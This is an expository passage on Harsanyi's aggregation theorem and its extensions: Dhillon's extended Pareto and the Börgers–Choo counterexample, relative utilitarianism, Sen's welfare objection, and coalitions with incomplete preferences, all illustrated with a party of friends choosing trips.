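Börgers and Choo (2017) showed in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)* that part (A) of the theorem is false. Extended Pareto, as Dhillon stated it, is not equivalent to weights that depend only on each person's own preference. In their longer article, they add that the errors affect both the statement and the proof of her main result, and that they do not know whether either can be repaired.

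One difficulty is that the theorem's condition on dimension can be read in two ways. In the printed theorem, the formula holds whenever the dimension is above two. If the rule covers all profiles, the stated equivalence fails, because a rule could follow the formula above dimension two and go against everyone's wishes on all other profiles. Börgers and Choo instead restrict the rule to profiles of dimension above two, and Dhillon confirmed to them that this is the right reading.

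On that reading, the proof has a weak point. Suppose there are four outcomes and a party of four friends. Each friend's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and is 0 throughout for anyone indifferent to everything. The friends have an aunt who is not in the party and whose preferences never change. The whole party and each trio rank lotteries by the sum of their members' utilities plus the aunt's. Each pair adds only half of the aunt's utility to its members', and each single friend follows their own preferences. The exception is any coalition whose members are all indifferent to everything, which is itself indifferent, as individualism requires.

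The party can be split into a friend and a trio or into two pairs, and either split includes the aunt once. The party's total is the sum of the totals of its two parts, so it must agree with the parts whenever they agree with each other. The sums would fail if one pair or trio consisted only of indifferent people, because the aunt's share would be missing. But then at most two friends would have any preferences, the dimension would be at most two, and the rule would not cover the profile.

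So this rule satisfies Dhillon's axiom on the restricted domain. But if each friend values A 0.1 more than B, and the aunt values B 1 more than A, the party goes to B by 0.6, a choice that no positive weights for the friends can produce.

Applying extended Pareto to every coalition would have immediately ruled out including the aunt's utility in the pair's preference. Ana and Ben each prefer A, but with half of the aunt's utility added, the pair prefers B. Dhillon meant to derive the rule for smaller coalitions from the rule for society by making everyone outside the coalition indifferent. But for a pair, that leaves at most two independent utilities, and the condition on dimension excludes every such profile.

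### A repair for people who agree on something

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi change both the axiom and the domain. Their rule assigns a ranking to every coalition at every profile, and that ranking depends only on the members' preferences. Extended Pareto applies to any two coalitions with no common member. They admit only preferences that rank a fixed lottery P strictly above a fixed lottery N, and they require richness in every full profile.

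Under these conditions, extended Pareto holds if and only if each person i has a positive weight $w(i, R_i)$ such that, for every coalition S,

$$\hat{u}_S = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w(i, R_i)\,\hat{u}_i}{\sum_{i \in S} w(i, R_i)}.$$

The weights are again unique up to a common factor. The formula is the same as for a fixed profile, except that a person's weight can now depend on their preference as well as on who they are.

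The proof applies the earlier theorem to each profile and then links the results. Suppose two profiles differ only in what Dan wants. Ana and Ben, as a pair, have the same ranking in both. If their individual preferences differ, that ranking fixes the ratio of their weights, so the ratio is the same in both profiles. If their preferences are identical, the proof compares each of them with somebody else. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi state the theorem for four or more people, although parts of their proof assume five. Four are enough if the chain of comparisons includes one extra profile.

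Ties aside, the restricted domain admits half of all possible preferences, because reversing a preference that puts P above N gives one that puts N above P. If every preference were as likely as its reverse, and four people formed their preferences independently, only one profile in sixteen would satisfy the restriction. The rule does not apply in a year when one of the friends would rather stay at home than go to P.

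The restriction is also stronger than minimal agreement at each profile, because everyone must agree about the same two lotteries at every profile. If four people all prefer A to B but one of them prefers N to P, the theorem doesn't cover them. This restriction may be acceptable for a group with a settled common purpose, such as a family that always prefers having a home to having none. It is hard for an electorate to meet, because some people want exactly the opposite of what others want. The repair therefore leaves open whether some version of Dhillon's result holds on a domain close to her own.

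Börgers and Choo instead assume the crucial step. Their separability axiom requires that the rate at which the group trades off two people's interests depends only on those two people's preferences. They note that Dhillon's version of extended Pareto already implies this, because her rule for a pair does not depend on anyone else's preferences. For three or more people, separability and strong Pareto at every profile together give each person a weight that depends only on that person's own preference, without requiring rankings for subgroups.

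They require independent prospects at every profile, though not agreement on any pair of lotteries, and they let each person's preference vary independently of the others'. As a result, no two people can have the same preference, even at different profiles. If Ben could have a certain preference at one profile and Chloe could have it at another, both would have it at some profile, which independent prospects forbids.

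| | Dhillon | Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi | Börgers and Choo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main condition | Extended Pareto for splits of society | Extended Pareto for all coalitions | Strong Pareto and separability |
| Profiles covered | Dimension above two | All prefer P to N, not all on one line | Independent prospects |
| Cannot occur | Everyone's utility a combination of the same two | Someone who prefers N to P | Two people with the same preference |
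| Own-preference weights follow | No | Yes | Yes |

Börgers and Choo point out that Marcus Fleming used an axiom similar to separability in 1952, in an argument for weighted sums that did not involve lotteries. Harsanyi defended Fleming's axiom in 1955, arguing that a social choice should depend only on the interests of the people it affects, although his own theorem did not use the axiom. His argument is a good reason to ignore Dan when a choice matters only to Ben and Chloe, but it doesn't rule out the view that how much Chloe should count depends on how isolated she is. Someone who holds that view would have to reject extended Pareto across profiles, and accept that a group may move away from A because one of its members has come to like A more.

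### Adding anonymity

The weight $w(i, R_i)$ can still depend on the person's name. Ana might count for twice as much as Ben would if he had her preferences. Anonymity rules this out by requiring the group's ranking to stay the same when people swap preferences.

Suppose Ana has utility u, Ben has v and Chloe has t, all linearly independent. If Ana and Ben exchange preferences, the group's ranking must not change. Since the coefficients are unique up to a common factor, the coefficient of u has to keep its ratio to the coefficient of t. Before the exchange u had Ana's weight, afterwards it has Ben's, and Chloe's weight is the same throughout. It follows that

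$$w(\text{Ana}, u) = w(\text{Ben}, u).$$

The weight then depends only on a person's preference, not on who the person is, and every coalition ranks lotteries by the sum of $w(R_i)\,\hat{u}_i$. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi state this for five or more people on their restricted domain. Börgers and Choo cannot use the ordinary definition of anonymity, because exchanging two people's preferences always produces a profile outside their domain. Instead, they require the trade-offs to converge to the right values as one profile approaches a rearrangement of another.

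Anonymity allows people to have different weights. It requires only that the group preference stay the same when members exchange preferences. Suppose Ben's preference carries weight 2 and Chloe's carries weight 3. If they exchange preferences, Ben then has weight 3 and Chloe has weight 2, and the party ranks every lottery as it did before. The rule about bad taste is also anonymous, since it gives weight 0.01 to anybody who prefers A to B.

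Anonymity cannot replace extended Pareto. The minority rule is anonymous because it mentions no names, yet it makes Ben's weight relative to Chloe's depend on what Ana wants. Börgers and Choo report a similar case from Dhillon's later work with Mertens. Without an assumption of continuity, its axioms allow a person's weight to depend on how many others have the same preferences.

The function w remains open, and different choices of w can lead to different trips. One anonymous rule, relative utilitarianism, divides each person's utility by the distance between their best and worst outcomes. Dhillon mentions another that divides it by a kind of standard deviation across the outcomes. The distance is 1 for each of the original three friends, so the first rule gives them equal weights. With all four outcomes counted equally, the standard deviation is about 0.43 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben and Chloe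 each, so the second rule gives Ana about 15% more weight than each of the others. If the party must choose between a certain trip to A and a 32% chance of P, with no trip otherwise, it chooses A under the first rule and the chance of P under the second.

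## Which positive weights, and do they compare people's welfare?

The range and the standard deviation lead the party to different choices because they measure Ana's utility in different units. Extended Pareto allows both. The theorem requires each person's weight to be positive but doesn't determine its size, because multiplying a person's utilities by ten divides their weight by ten.

Equal weights therefore mean nothing until someone chooses the scales. Suppose a party gives Ben a weight of 999 and the other two friends a weight of 1 each, on the scale from N to P. If we change Ben's scale so that P is worth 999 to him, the same party gives all three friends a weight of 1.

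Economists often use money as the common scale, and Peitler and Schlag show that this choice is arbitrary too. Suppose one person values a bottle of wine as much as three dollars, and another values a dollar as much as two bottles. We can give the first person a bottle or the second person two dollars. Measured in dollars, the bottle is worth 3 to the first person and the cash is worth 2 to the second. Measured in bottles, the bottle is worth 1 and the cash is worth 4. So if we give the two people equal weight, the bottle is the better gift when we measure in dollars, and the cash is better when we measure in bottles.

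### Dividing by the distance from worst to best

Relative utilitarianism is the best-known way to choose the scales. If $M_i$ is the utility of person i's best outcome and $m_i$ that of the worst, the group ranks lotteries by

$$U(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - m_i}{M_i - m_i}.$$

Each fraction runs from 0 to 1, and the original units cancel. (A person who is indifferent between all outcomes has no range to divide by, and drops out of the sum.)

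For the original three friends, this scale is the same as the one from N to P. When Dev joins them, he values A at 3 and B at −1 on the scale from N to P, so his utilities span 4. Dividing them by 4 gives him a weight of 1/4 on that scale, while the others keep a weight of 1.

| | N | P | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev, on the scale from N to P | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Dev, on his own scale from 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
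| Party's total if Dev's weight is 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Party's total if Dev's weight is 1/4 | 0 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

With a weight of 1 for Dev, the party is indifferent between P and A. Under relative utilitarianism it clearly prefers P.

Dev's choices between lotteries don't settle whether this is fair to him. They show that the difference between A and B matters four times as much to him as the difference between P and N, but not whether he cares enormously about A and B or hardly at all about P and N. Relative utilitarianism treats the distance from his worst trip to his best as equal to everyone else's, so his preference for P over N counts a quarter as much as Ben's.

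The choice of scale can also change a policy recommendation. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist who charges students $20 and adults $35 if the law allows separate prices, and charges everyone $30 if it doesn't. Consumer surplus is the amount by which buyers' valuations exceed what they pay.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
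| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |

One price is better if gains are added up in dollars. But students could gain at most $40,000 from this market and adults at most $245,000, their surpluses when the price equals the cost of production, here zero. Separate prices give each group 0.25 of its maximum gain, while one price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. Relative utilitarianism favours separate prices if the two groups are equally large, but one price if students make up less than about 29% of the buyers.

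### Why the range and not the standard deviation?

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived the rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of those axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how members rank those two. Arrow's axioms allow only a dictatorship, and Börgers and Choo note that Amartya Sen proved that this also holds when members have vN-M preferences.

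Dhillon and Mertens open with a quotation that explains why we have to give up Arrow's independence axiom. To establish that one person's preference for x over y is stronger than another's for y over x, we have to see how both people compare x and y with other options, but under the axiom, the group can't use that information.

Their replacement concerns only redundant alternatives. An outcome is redundant if everybody finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other outcomes. Adding or removing such an outcome must not affect how the group ranks the rest. The remaining axioms include anonymity, continuity, and a weak monotonicity condition in place of extended Pareto.

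The standard deviation violates the weakened axiom. Suppose the travel agent lists a second resort that all three original friends like as much as B. Counting it as a fifth outcome lowers the standard deviation from about 0.43 to 0.40 for Ana, and from 0.50 to 0.49 for Ben and Chloe. Ana's weight relative to theirs rises from about 1.15 to about 1.22, even though the new resort is redundant. The range stays at 1 for all three. A redundant outcome never changes a range, because it can't be better than someone's best outcome or worse than their worst.

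Börgers and Choo use a similar idea in a short proof. Separability gives each person a weight that depends only on that person's own preference. Suppose Ben's value for outcome b changes, while a remains his best outcome and c his worst. Suppose also that everyone else is indifferent between a, b and c. Then b is redundant both before and after the change, because some lottery over a and c is as good as b for everyone. Börgers and Choo's invariance axiom therefore requires the rates at which the group trades Ben's interests against the others' to stay the same, so his weight on the scale from 0 to 1 doesn't change either.

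Repeating this for one outcome at a time can turn any preference in Börgers and Choo's domain into any other. Ben's weight on that scale is therefore the same whatever he wants, so he can't be given less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal. To construct a suitable domain, Börgers and Choo need at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people. They leave open whether a natural set of axioms gives relative utilitarianism for all profiles.

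When utilities are added, a small change in individual preferences can change the group preference abruptly. Börgers and Choo give the example of two people whose utilities for three outcomes are (1, 0.5 + ε, 0) and (0, 0.5 − 0.5ε, 1). The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1, so the pair prefers the middle outcome for any positive ε, however small. At ε = 0, the two people have opposite preferences and the pair is indifferent among all three outcomes. Graciela Chichilnisky proved that no anonymous rule that respects unanimity can avoid all such jumps, so Dhillon and Mertens had to use a more intricate notion of continuity.

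### Equal weights from one set of preferences

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, need only a single profile. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. For any lottery x, let $\Phi_i(x)$ be the probability p at which i is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives i's best outcome with probability p and i's worst outcome otherwise. The strength of i's preference for x over y is then $\Phi_i(x) - \Phi_i(y)$.

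Their impartiality axiom applies when two people disagree about x and y and everybody else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent. For the original friends, the choice between A and B is such a case. Ben prefers A by 1, Chloe prefers B by 1, and Ana is indifferent, so the party must be indifferent and Ben and Chloe must have equal weights. Under independent prospects, a case like this exists for every two people. Harsanyi's theorem supplies positive weights, and the axiom gives

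$$w_j\,[\Phi_j(x) - \Phi_j(y)] = w_k\,[\Phi_k(y) - \Phi_k(x)].$$

The two brackets are equal and positive, so $w_j = w_k$.

With Dev in the party there are four people and only four outcomes, so independent prospects fails and the theorem no longer covers the whole party, though it still covers each pair. Suppose Ben and Dev must choose between P for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B. On their own scales from 0 to 1, Ben values P at 1 and the lottery at 0.75, while Dev values P at 0.5 and the lottery at 0.75. Impartiality makes the pair indifferent. On the scale from N to P, Ben loses 0.25 if they take the lottery instead of P and Dev gains 1, so Dev's weight must be a quarter of Ben's. All four friends prefer P to N and their preferences do not all lie on one line, so by extended Pareto the same ratio holds in every coalition that contains both Ben and Dev.

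Karni and Weymark present their result as a correction to Mongin and d'Aspremont, who wrote in 1998 that equal weights seem to require a condition linking different profiles. The correction is sound, but the equal weights depend mostly on the choice of scale. If we measured strength of preference on the scale from N to P instead, the same proof would give everyone, including Dev, a weight of 1 on that scale. Karni and Weymark offer some reasons for their measure, such as its simplicity, but call all of them contentious.

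Börgers and Choo reason in the opposite direction, from a planner's choices to the comparisons the planner is making. Suppose a planner for the original friends is indifferent between a certain trip to A and a 50% chance of B, with no trip otherwise. Switching from the gamble to the certain trip raises Ben's expected utility by 1 and lowers Chloe's by 0.5, so the planner's indifference shows that Chloe's weight is twice Ben's. Börgers and Choo describe their approach as positive and don't ask whether the planner ought to weight people this way.

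### The price of using extremes

Because the range depends on the best and worst outcomes, adding or removing an extreme outcome can reverse the group's ranking of two others. Karni and Weymark call this arguably unsatisfactory. Suppose the party of four must choose between a guaranteed trip to B and a 20% chance of P, with no trip otherwise. Then A, which had been available, becomes fully booked, so Dev's utilities now run only from −1 to 1.

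| | Dev's weight | Total for B | Total for the chance of P | Party chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is available | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | B |
| A is fully booked | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | the chance of P |

Neither lottery gives any chance of A, and nobody has changed their mind about B or P. Dev dislikes B, and his dislike counts for more once his favourite trip is gone.

Peitler and Schlag distinguish two versions of relative utilitarianism. One calculates ranges over the menu, meaning the currently feasible outcomes, and gives the results in the table. The other calculates ranges over every outcome possible in the setting, so Dev's weight stays at 1/4 whether or not A is booked. Peitler and Schlag derive both versions from vN-M rationality, strong Pareto, anonymity and two further axioms, provided there are at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n people.

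In the menu version, the group must ignore preferences about anything off the menu. In the setting version, the ranking of two options must not depend on what else is on the menu. The two requirements cannot both hold in full, so each version relaxes one of them. The relaxed requirement applies only to outcomes that each person finds as good as some lottery over the others, possibly a different lottery for each person. An outcome may therefore affect the ranking if even one person finds it better than all the others or worse than all of them.

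Peitler and Schlag borrow a case from Pearce to show why outcomes off the menu can matter. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under one option and 1,000 under another. A fifth child dies of an illness under the first option and is cured under the second. If we include possible outcomes in which one of the other four dies, the extra toy counts for little by comparison. The menu version can use only the two feasible options and scales each child's utility from 0 to 1 over them, so the option with the extra toys wins by 4 to 1.

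The setting version avoids this result, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are possible. If the list included a trip that Dev would value at 99, his weight would fall to 1/100. Peitler and Schlag criticise another theory for taking its set of relevant outcomes as given, since a planner could pick the set to justify nearly any decision. The same criticism applies to their own setting wherever it has no natural limits.

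### Is the sum a sum of well-being?

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being. Sen objected in 1976, and Weymark later made the objection precise. A vN-M preference is only an order of lotteries, and many functions represent the same order. If the non-negative functions $u_{\text{Ben}}$ and $u_{\text{Chloe}}$ represent Ben's and Chloe's preferences, so do their squares, $v_{\text{Ben}}$ and $v_{\text{Chloe}}$. A party that ranks lotteries by $u_{\text{Ben}} + u_{\text{Chloe}}$ therefore also ranks them by $\sqrt{v_{\text{Ben}}} + \sqrt{v_{\text{Chloe}}}$. The preferences don't show that the $u$ functions, rather than the $v$ functions, measure how well off the two people are.

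Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a case where everyone's vN-M utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total well-being is the same as if they had 10 and 0, but their utilities sum to about 4.5 instead of 3.2. A group that ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities therefore prefers the equal outcome, because gains count for more when they go to somebody badly off. This view is prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism, yet the group can satisfy every axiom of the theorem.

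The theorem connects people's attitude to risk with the group's attitude to inequality. These people are cautious about their own well-being, and each would prefer 5 units for certain to a coin toss between 10 and 0. Their caution and the group's aversion to inequality both come from the square root. If people were neutral about risks to their well-being and the group were impartial between them, it would rank outcomes by total well-being.

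Harsanyi's best reply, which Mongin (1994) quotes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, is that we study choices under risk to measure how much importance a person attaches to each alternative. On this view, if someone would accept a 10% chance of P in place of a certain trip to C, we learn something about how they value C and P, and not only about their attitude to gambling. The reply is plausible for many everyday choices, but caution about risk could still affect the numbers, and Sen's objection requires only that it could.

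Another defence, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take from the philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves, starts from doubt that quantities of well-being have a clear meaning. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to length, area or volume. If "twice as well off" is just as ambiguous, we may use lotteries to define it. The weighted sum then measures well-being by definition. This defends utilitarianism against Sen's objection but makes it a much less surprising conclusion.

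Mongin divides Sen's criticism into two demands. One is that the weights should be independent of the utilities they apply to, and preferably all equal to 1. Mongin meets most of this demand with a rule that takes utility functions as its input instead of preferences. If the ranking of two options depends only on the members' utilities for those two, and the rule satisfies Pareto indifference and the vN-M axioms, the weights are the same whatever the members' utility functions are. Strong Pareto makes the weights positive, and anonymity makes them equal. But the ranking now depends on the scale of each member's utilities, so if Ben's are multiplied by ten, the rule treats him as having ten times as much at stake.

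Mongin also traces the comparisons between people to the independence axiom. If an observer ranks outcomes solely by the members' utilities, the axiom holds exactly when the ranking stays the same after adding a constant to any one person's utilities and multiplying everybody's by a common positive factor. These changes preserve the proportions between people's gains and losses, but can alter who is worst off. An observer who accepts independence can therefore weigh Ben's gain against Chloe's loss, but can't give priority to whoever has the least utility.

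D'Aspremont and Mongin hold the members' preferences fixed and reach the same equivalence by varying only the vN-M functions that represent them. They trace the ethical content of Harsanyi's theorem to three assumptions: that only vN-M functions may represent the members, that only the members' utilities matter, and that the observer's own ranking obeys independence. Sen's objection is to the first assumption.

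The other demand is that the utilities should have a meaning of their own, and here Mongin largely agrees with Sen. It does not follow logically that a vN-M function measures how intensely people prefer things, and Mongin considers the empirical evidence for this mostly unfavourable. Only a normative claim could justify using the function that way. Karni and Weymark openly make one. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1938 called equal capacity for satisfaction an ethical principle rather than a scientific finding, and they treat people as having equal capacities even if they don't. That is a reasonable way to share influence among travellers, but a poor way to measure their welfare if Dev's trips really do affect his well-being four times as much as Ben's affect his.

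Harsanyi claimed that his theorem does not require comparisons of welfare between people to be possible. Broome disagrees, arguing that completeness already assumes they are possible. Completeness requires the group to rank every pair of lotteries, including those in which Ben gains and Chloe loses, so the group must be able to weigh his gain against her loss. The theorem adds only the form of this weighing. Mongin accepts that Harsanyi's premises assume such comparisons but doubts that completeness alone does, because a group that consistently ranked only some of these pairs would also be making comparisons.

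## What if a coalition cannot compare some options?

Ben and Chloe may agree that neither of them should count for more than twice as much as the other, but not agree on an exact ratio. On the scale from N to P, the pair's value for A could then be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. The pair prefers a trip to A over a 30% chance of P, because A is worth more than 0.3 at every ratio they accept. But it can't compare A with a 50% chance of P, because A is worth more than 0.5 at some of those ratios and less at others.

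Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If Ben and Chloe were indifferent between A and a 50% chance of P, raising the chance to 51% would make them prefer the chance of P. But they can't compare the two options, and they still can't after the increase.

Baucells and Shapley allow gaps like this in a coalition's ranking but not in an individual's, and they keep the other vN-M axioms. They ask how many comparisons a group must already be able to make before extended Pareto determines the rest.

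### A cone in place of a single utility

An incomplete preference needs a set of utilities instead of one. Let U be a closed convex cone, which contains every positive multiple of its members and every sum of them. Then

$$x \succsim_U y \iff u(x) \geq u(y) \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

The coalition cannot compare x and y if the utilities in U disagree about them. Baucells and Samet explain that every preference that satisfies the remaining axioms has a cone of this kind, and that the preference is complete exactly when the cone consists of the multiples of a single utility.

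In the plane where the friends are points, a complete preference is one point and an incomplete one is a convex region. Ben and Chloe's region is the segment from (1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 1/3). With a larger region, fewer pairs of options can be compared, because more utilities have to rank each pair the same way.

Extended Pareto becomes two conditions on cones. For disjoint coalitions S and T, the first clause of the rule is equivalent to

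$$U_{S \cup T} \subseteq U_S + U_T,$$

where the sum contains every utility u + v with u from S's cone and v from T's. The strict clause adds that the union's cone must contain at least one utility from the relative interior of that sum:

$$U_{S \cup T} \cap \operatorname{ri}(U_S + U_T) \neq \varnothing.$$

To see why the interior matters, suppose S strictly prefers x to y and T finds x at least as good as y. Then no utility in the sum is higher at y than at x, and at least one is higher at x. Any utility in the interior must also be higher at x. If it were equal at both, a small step directly away from a utility that is higher at x would stay inside the sum and reach one that is higher at y, which is impossible.

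These conditions are easy to satisfy. Every coalition could keep all the non-negative combinations of its members' utilities, and so rank two lotteries only when its members agree. Extended Pareto would then hold without anyone comparing Ben's gains with Chloe's losses. The pair's cone would include Ben's own utility, in which Chloe has zero weight. But it would also include combinations in which both have positive weight, so if Ben were indifferent and Chloe were not, the pair would still follow Chloe.

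### Exchange rates between people

Baucells and Shapley describe a pair's complete preference as a comparison of the two people's utility units. Suppose Ana and Ben have settled on weights of 1 and 2, and Ben and Chloe on 2 and 3, but Ana and Chloe have settled nothing. The party's region must lie on both segments that join these pairs' points to the remaining friend, and as before the segments cross only at (1/3, 1/2). The party therefore has a complete preference with weights 1, 2 and 3. This completeness, which we assumed earlier, now follows from the preferences of two pairs.

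The weights work like exchange rates. One unit of Chloe's utility offsets 1.5 units of Ben's, and one unit of Ben's offsets 2 of Ana's, so one unit of Chloe's should offset 3 of Ana's. If Ana and Chloe counted equally instead, which conflicts with the other two agreements, the party could take one unit from Chloe to give Ben 1.5, take Ben's 1.5 to give Ana 3, and take Ana's 3 to give Chloe 3. Each pair would be indifferent to its own exchange, but Chloe would end up with 2 more units and nobody would have fewer. Baucells and Shapley's "no arbitrage" condition rules this out.

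Ana and Chloe don't have to settle on exactly 3, because they may remain undecided. Their range of rates must then include 3, and not as one of its ends. A range from 2 to 4 is acceptable, but a range from 3 to 4 is not. To see why, compare these two lotteries:

| | 30% A, 40% B, 30% N | 30% P, 70% N |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ana and Chloe at a rate of 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
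| Ana and Chloe at a rate of 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Party with weights 1, 2 and 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With a range from 3 to 4, Ana and Chloe as a pair strictly prefer the lottery on the left, and Ben is indifferent. The party would have to prefer it too, but the party is indifferent.

A larger group can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each person and a line between any two people who have a complete preference as a pair. If the lines connect everybody, directly or through others, the whole group has a complete preference with positive weights. A group of n people needs only n − 1 lines, arranged as a tree, which is a connected graph without loops. Baucells and Samet restate the theorem this way. Baucells and Shapley's own summary assumes that every pair has a complete preference. Every coalition then has one too, and the weights come from any n − 1 pairs that form a tree.

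Baucells and Sarin turn the theorem into a procedure for committees. In their example, four members agree on how each option scores on three criteria but disagree on how much each criterion matters.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Member's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3/2 |
| Member 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| Member 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3/4 |
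| Committee | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.37 | |

The last column comes from three conversations. Members 1 and 2 compromise on 0.22 for criterion 1, which is 60% of the way from member 1's figure to member 2's, so member 2 gets 3/2 of member 1's weight. Members 1 and 3 compromise on 0.12 for the same criterion, which gives member 3 a quarter of member 1's weight. Members 3 and 4 settle on 0.25 for criterion 3, which gives member 4 three times member 3's weight. Multiplying along the tree gives member 4 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 of member 1's weight. The procedure therefore gives member 2 twice the weight of member 4, even though those two never negotiate.

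In theory, any tree will do. Baucells and Sarin leave open whether the choice of tree would systematically affect the weights in practice, but there is some reason to expect problems, because errors can compound. If twenty people negotiate in a chain and each new weight is 10% too high relative to the one before, the ratio of the last person's weight to the first's is about six times its correct value. If everyone instead negotiates with the same colleague and no rate is off by more than a factor of 1.1, no ratio in the group is off by more than a factor of 1.21. Baucells and Sarin advise against relying on the minimum number of agreements. They would show each pair everything its compromise implies and let the pair revise it.

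The theorem also requires any three members' utilities to be linearly independent. Ben, Dan and Chloe's are not, because Dan's is halfway between the other two. Suppose Ben and Dan count equally as a pair, and so do Dan and Chloe, but Ben and Chloe haven't settled on any rate. Multiplying the two known rates would give all three members equal weights and B a value of 1/2. But the segments that must contain the trio's region lie along one line and overlap everywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. The trio may accept every value in that range, and then it can't compare B with a 50% chance of P, even though the two settled pairs link all three members.

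### Coalitions that overlap

Committees often reach agreement in groups of three or more without first settling how each pair would choose. Baucells and Samet show that such agreements can also be combined. If two coalitions have complete preferences and share at least one member, their union has a complete preference too. The result assumes independent prospects, meaning that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

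Part of the proof is a lemma that every coalition's cone contains a combination of its members' utilities with all weights positive, even if the coalition can compare very few options. Suppose this holds for two disjoint coalitions S and T. Adding one such combination from each gives a utility p in the sum of their cones, with positive weights for everyone in S and T. By the strict clause, the union's cone contains some utility u in the interior of that sum, so we can go from p through u and slightly beyond without leaving the sum. The endpoint has no negative weights, and u lies strictly between it and p, so all the weights in u are positive. Since the lemma is obvious for a single person, it holds by induction for coalitions of every size.

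The proof also uses the fact that if a utility belongs to a coalition's cone, deleting some members' terms leaves a utility in the cone of the coalition without them. Now let S and T have complete preferences, with weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, and let k belong to both. Take any utility $\sum \lambda_i u_i$ in the cone of their union. Deleting everyone outside S must leave a multiple of S's only utility, and the same applies to T, so

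$$\lambda_i = s\,\alpha_i \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \lambda_i = t\,\beta_i \text{ for } i \in T, \qquad s\,\alpha_k = t\,\beta_k.$$

Member k belongs to both coalitions, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are positive by the lemma, so s determines t. Every utility in the union's cone is therefore a multiple of a single utility, and the union's preference is complete.

Baucells and Samet give an example with seven people, in which the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7} have complete preferences. Person 3 belongs to the first three, and person 4 connects {2, 3, 4} to {4, 7}. The group of all seven therefore has a complete preference, and one list of positive weights works for the whole group and all four coalitions. The theorem about pairs would have required six linked pairs, but only one of these coalitions, {4, 7}, is a pair. Because {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share persons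 2 and 3, the ratio of those two people's weights must also be the same in both coalitions.

Independent prospects is a demanding condition, since seven people need at least eight outcomes to satisfy it. A four-person counterexample in the same article shows that it is not enough for any three of the utilities to be independent. Adding Gus to the original three friends gives a version of this counterexample. He values P, A and B at 1 and N at 0, so his point is (1, 1) and the four friends' points form a square.

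Suppose Ana and Ben count equally as a pair, and Ben, Chloe and Gus count equally as a trio. These two coalitions have complete preferences and share Ben. Whenever Ana and Ben are joined by just one of the others, they keep their equal weights but leave the newcomer's weight open. All the remaining pairs and trios rank only what their members unanimously agree on. (The published example lets the trio that corresponds to Ana, Ben and Gus use every combination of its members' utilities. That breaks extended Pareto, because two of the three have already fixed their ratio.)

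The party's region must lie on the segment from Ana to the other trio's joint point, (2/3, 2/3). It must also lie in the triangle whose corners are Chloe, Gus and the joint point of Ana and Ben, (1/2, 0). The part of the segment inside the triangle runs from (1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 2/3), and the party may accept every point on it. If it does, it is indifferent between A and B but can't compare either with a 50% chance of P.

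The agreements fail to settle the party's ranking because Ana's and Gus's utilities add up to the same total as Ben's and Chloe's. Different lists of weights, in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe, Gus, therefore describe the same ranking:

| Party's value for A and for B | Weights in which Ana and Ben are equal | Weights in which Ben, Chloe and Gus are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
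| 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2/3 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

For each agreement, every row has a list that satisfies it. If the four utilities were independent, each ranking would have only one list, and only equal weights would satisfy both agreements. The party would also have a complete preference if Ben and Chloe had settled their ratio as a pair and Chloe and Gus had settled theirs, since the theorem about pairs requires only three utilities at a time to be independent.

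### Members who are undecided themselves

So far we have assumed that each person can rank every lottery. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this assumption too. People may be unable to rank some options, and even if they can, an outsider may know their preferences only in part. Each member now has a convex set of utilities $\mathcal{U}_i$, and so does society.

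Suppose society obeys the first clause of strong Pareto. Then, under a technical condition that a form of minimal agreement guarantees, each utility in society's set has the form

$$u = \sum_i \theta_i\,u_i + \gamma, \qquad \theta_i \geq 0, \quad u_i \in \mathcal{U}_i.$$

Each of society's utilities is a weighted sum of one utility from every member's set. The utilities chosen from those sets may differ from one sum to another, and the weights may change with them. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, one of society's utilities gives the second person a weight of 1/4 and another gives them 3/4, each using a different one of that person's possible utilities. The weights can't be listed separately from the utilities, because the second person's weight depends on which of their utilities is used.

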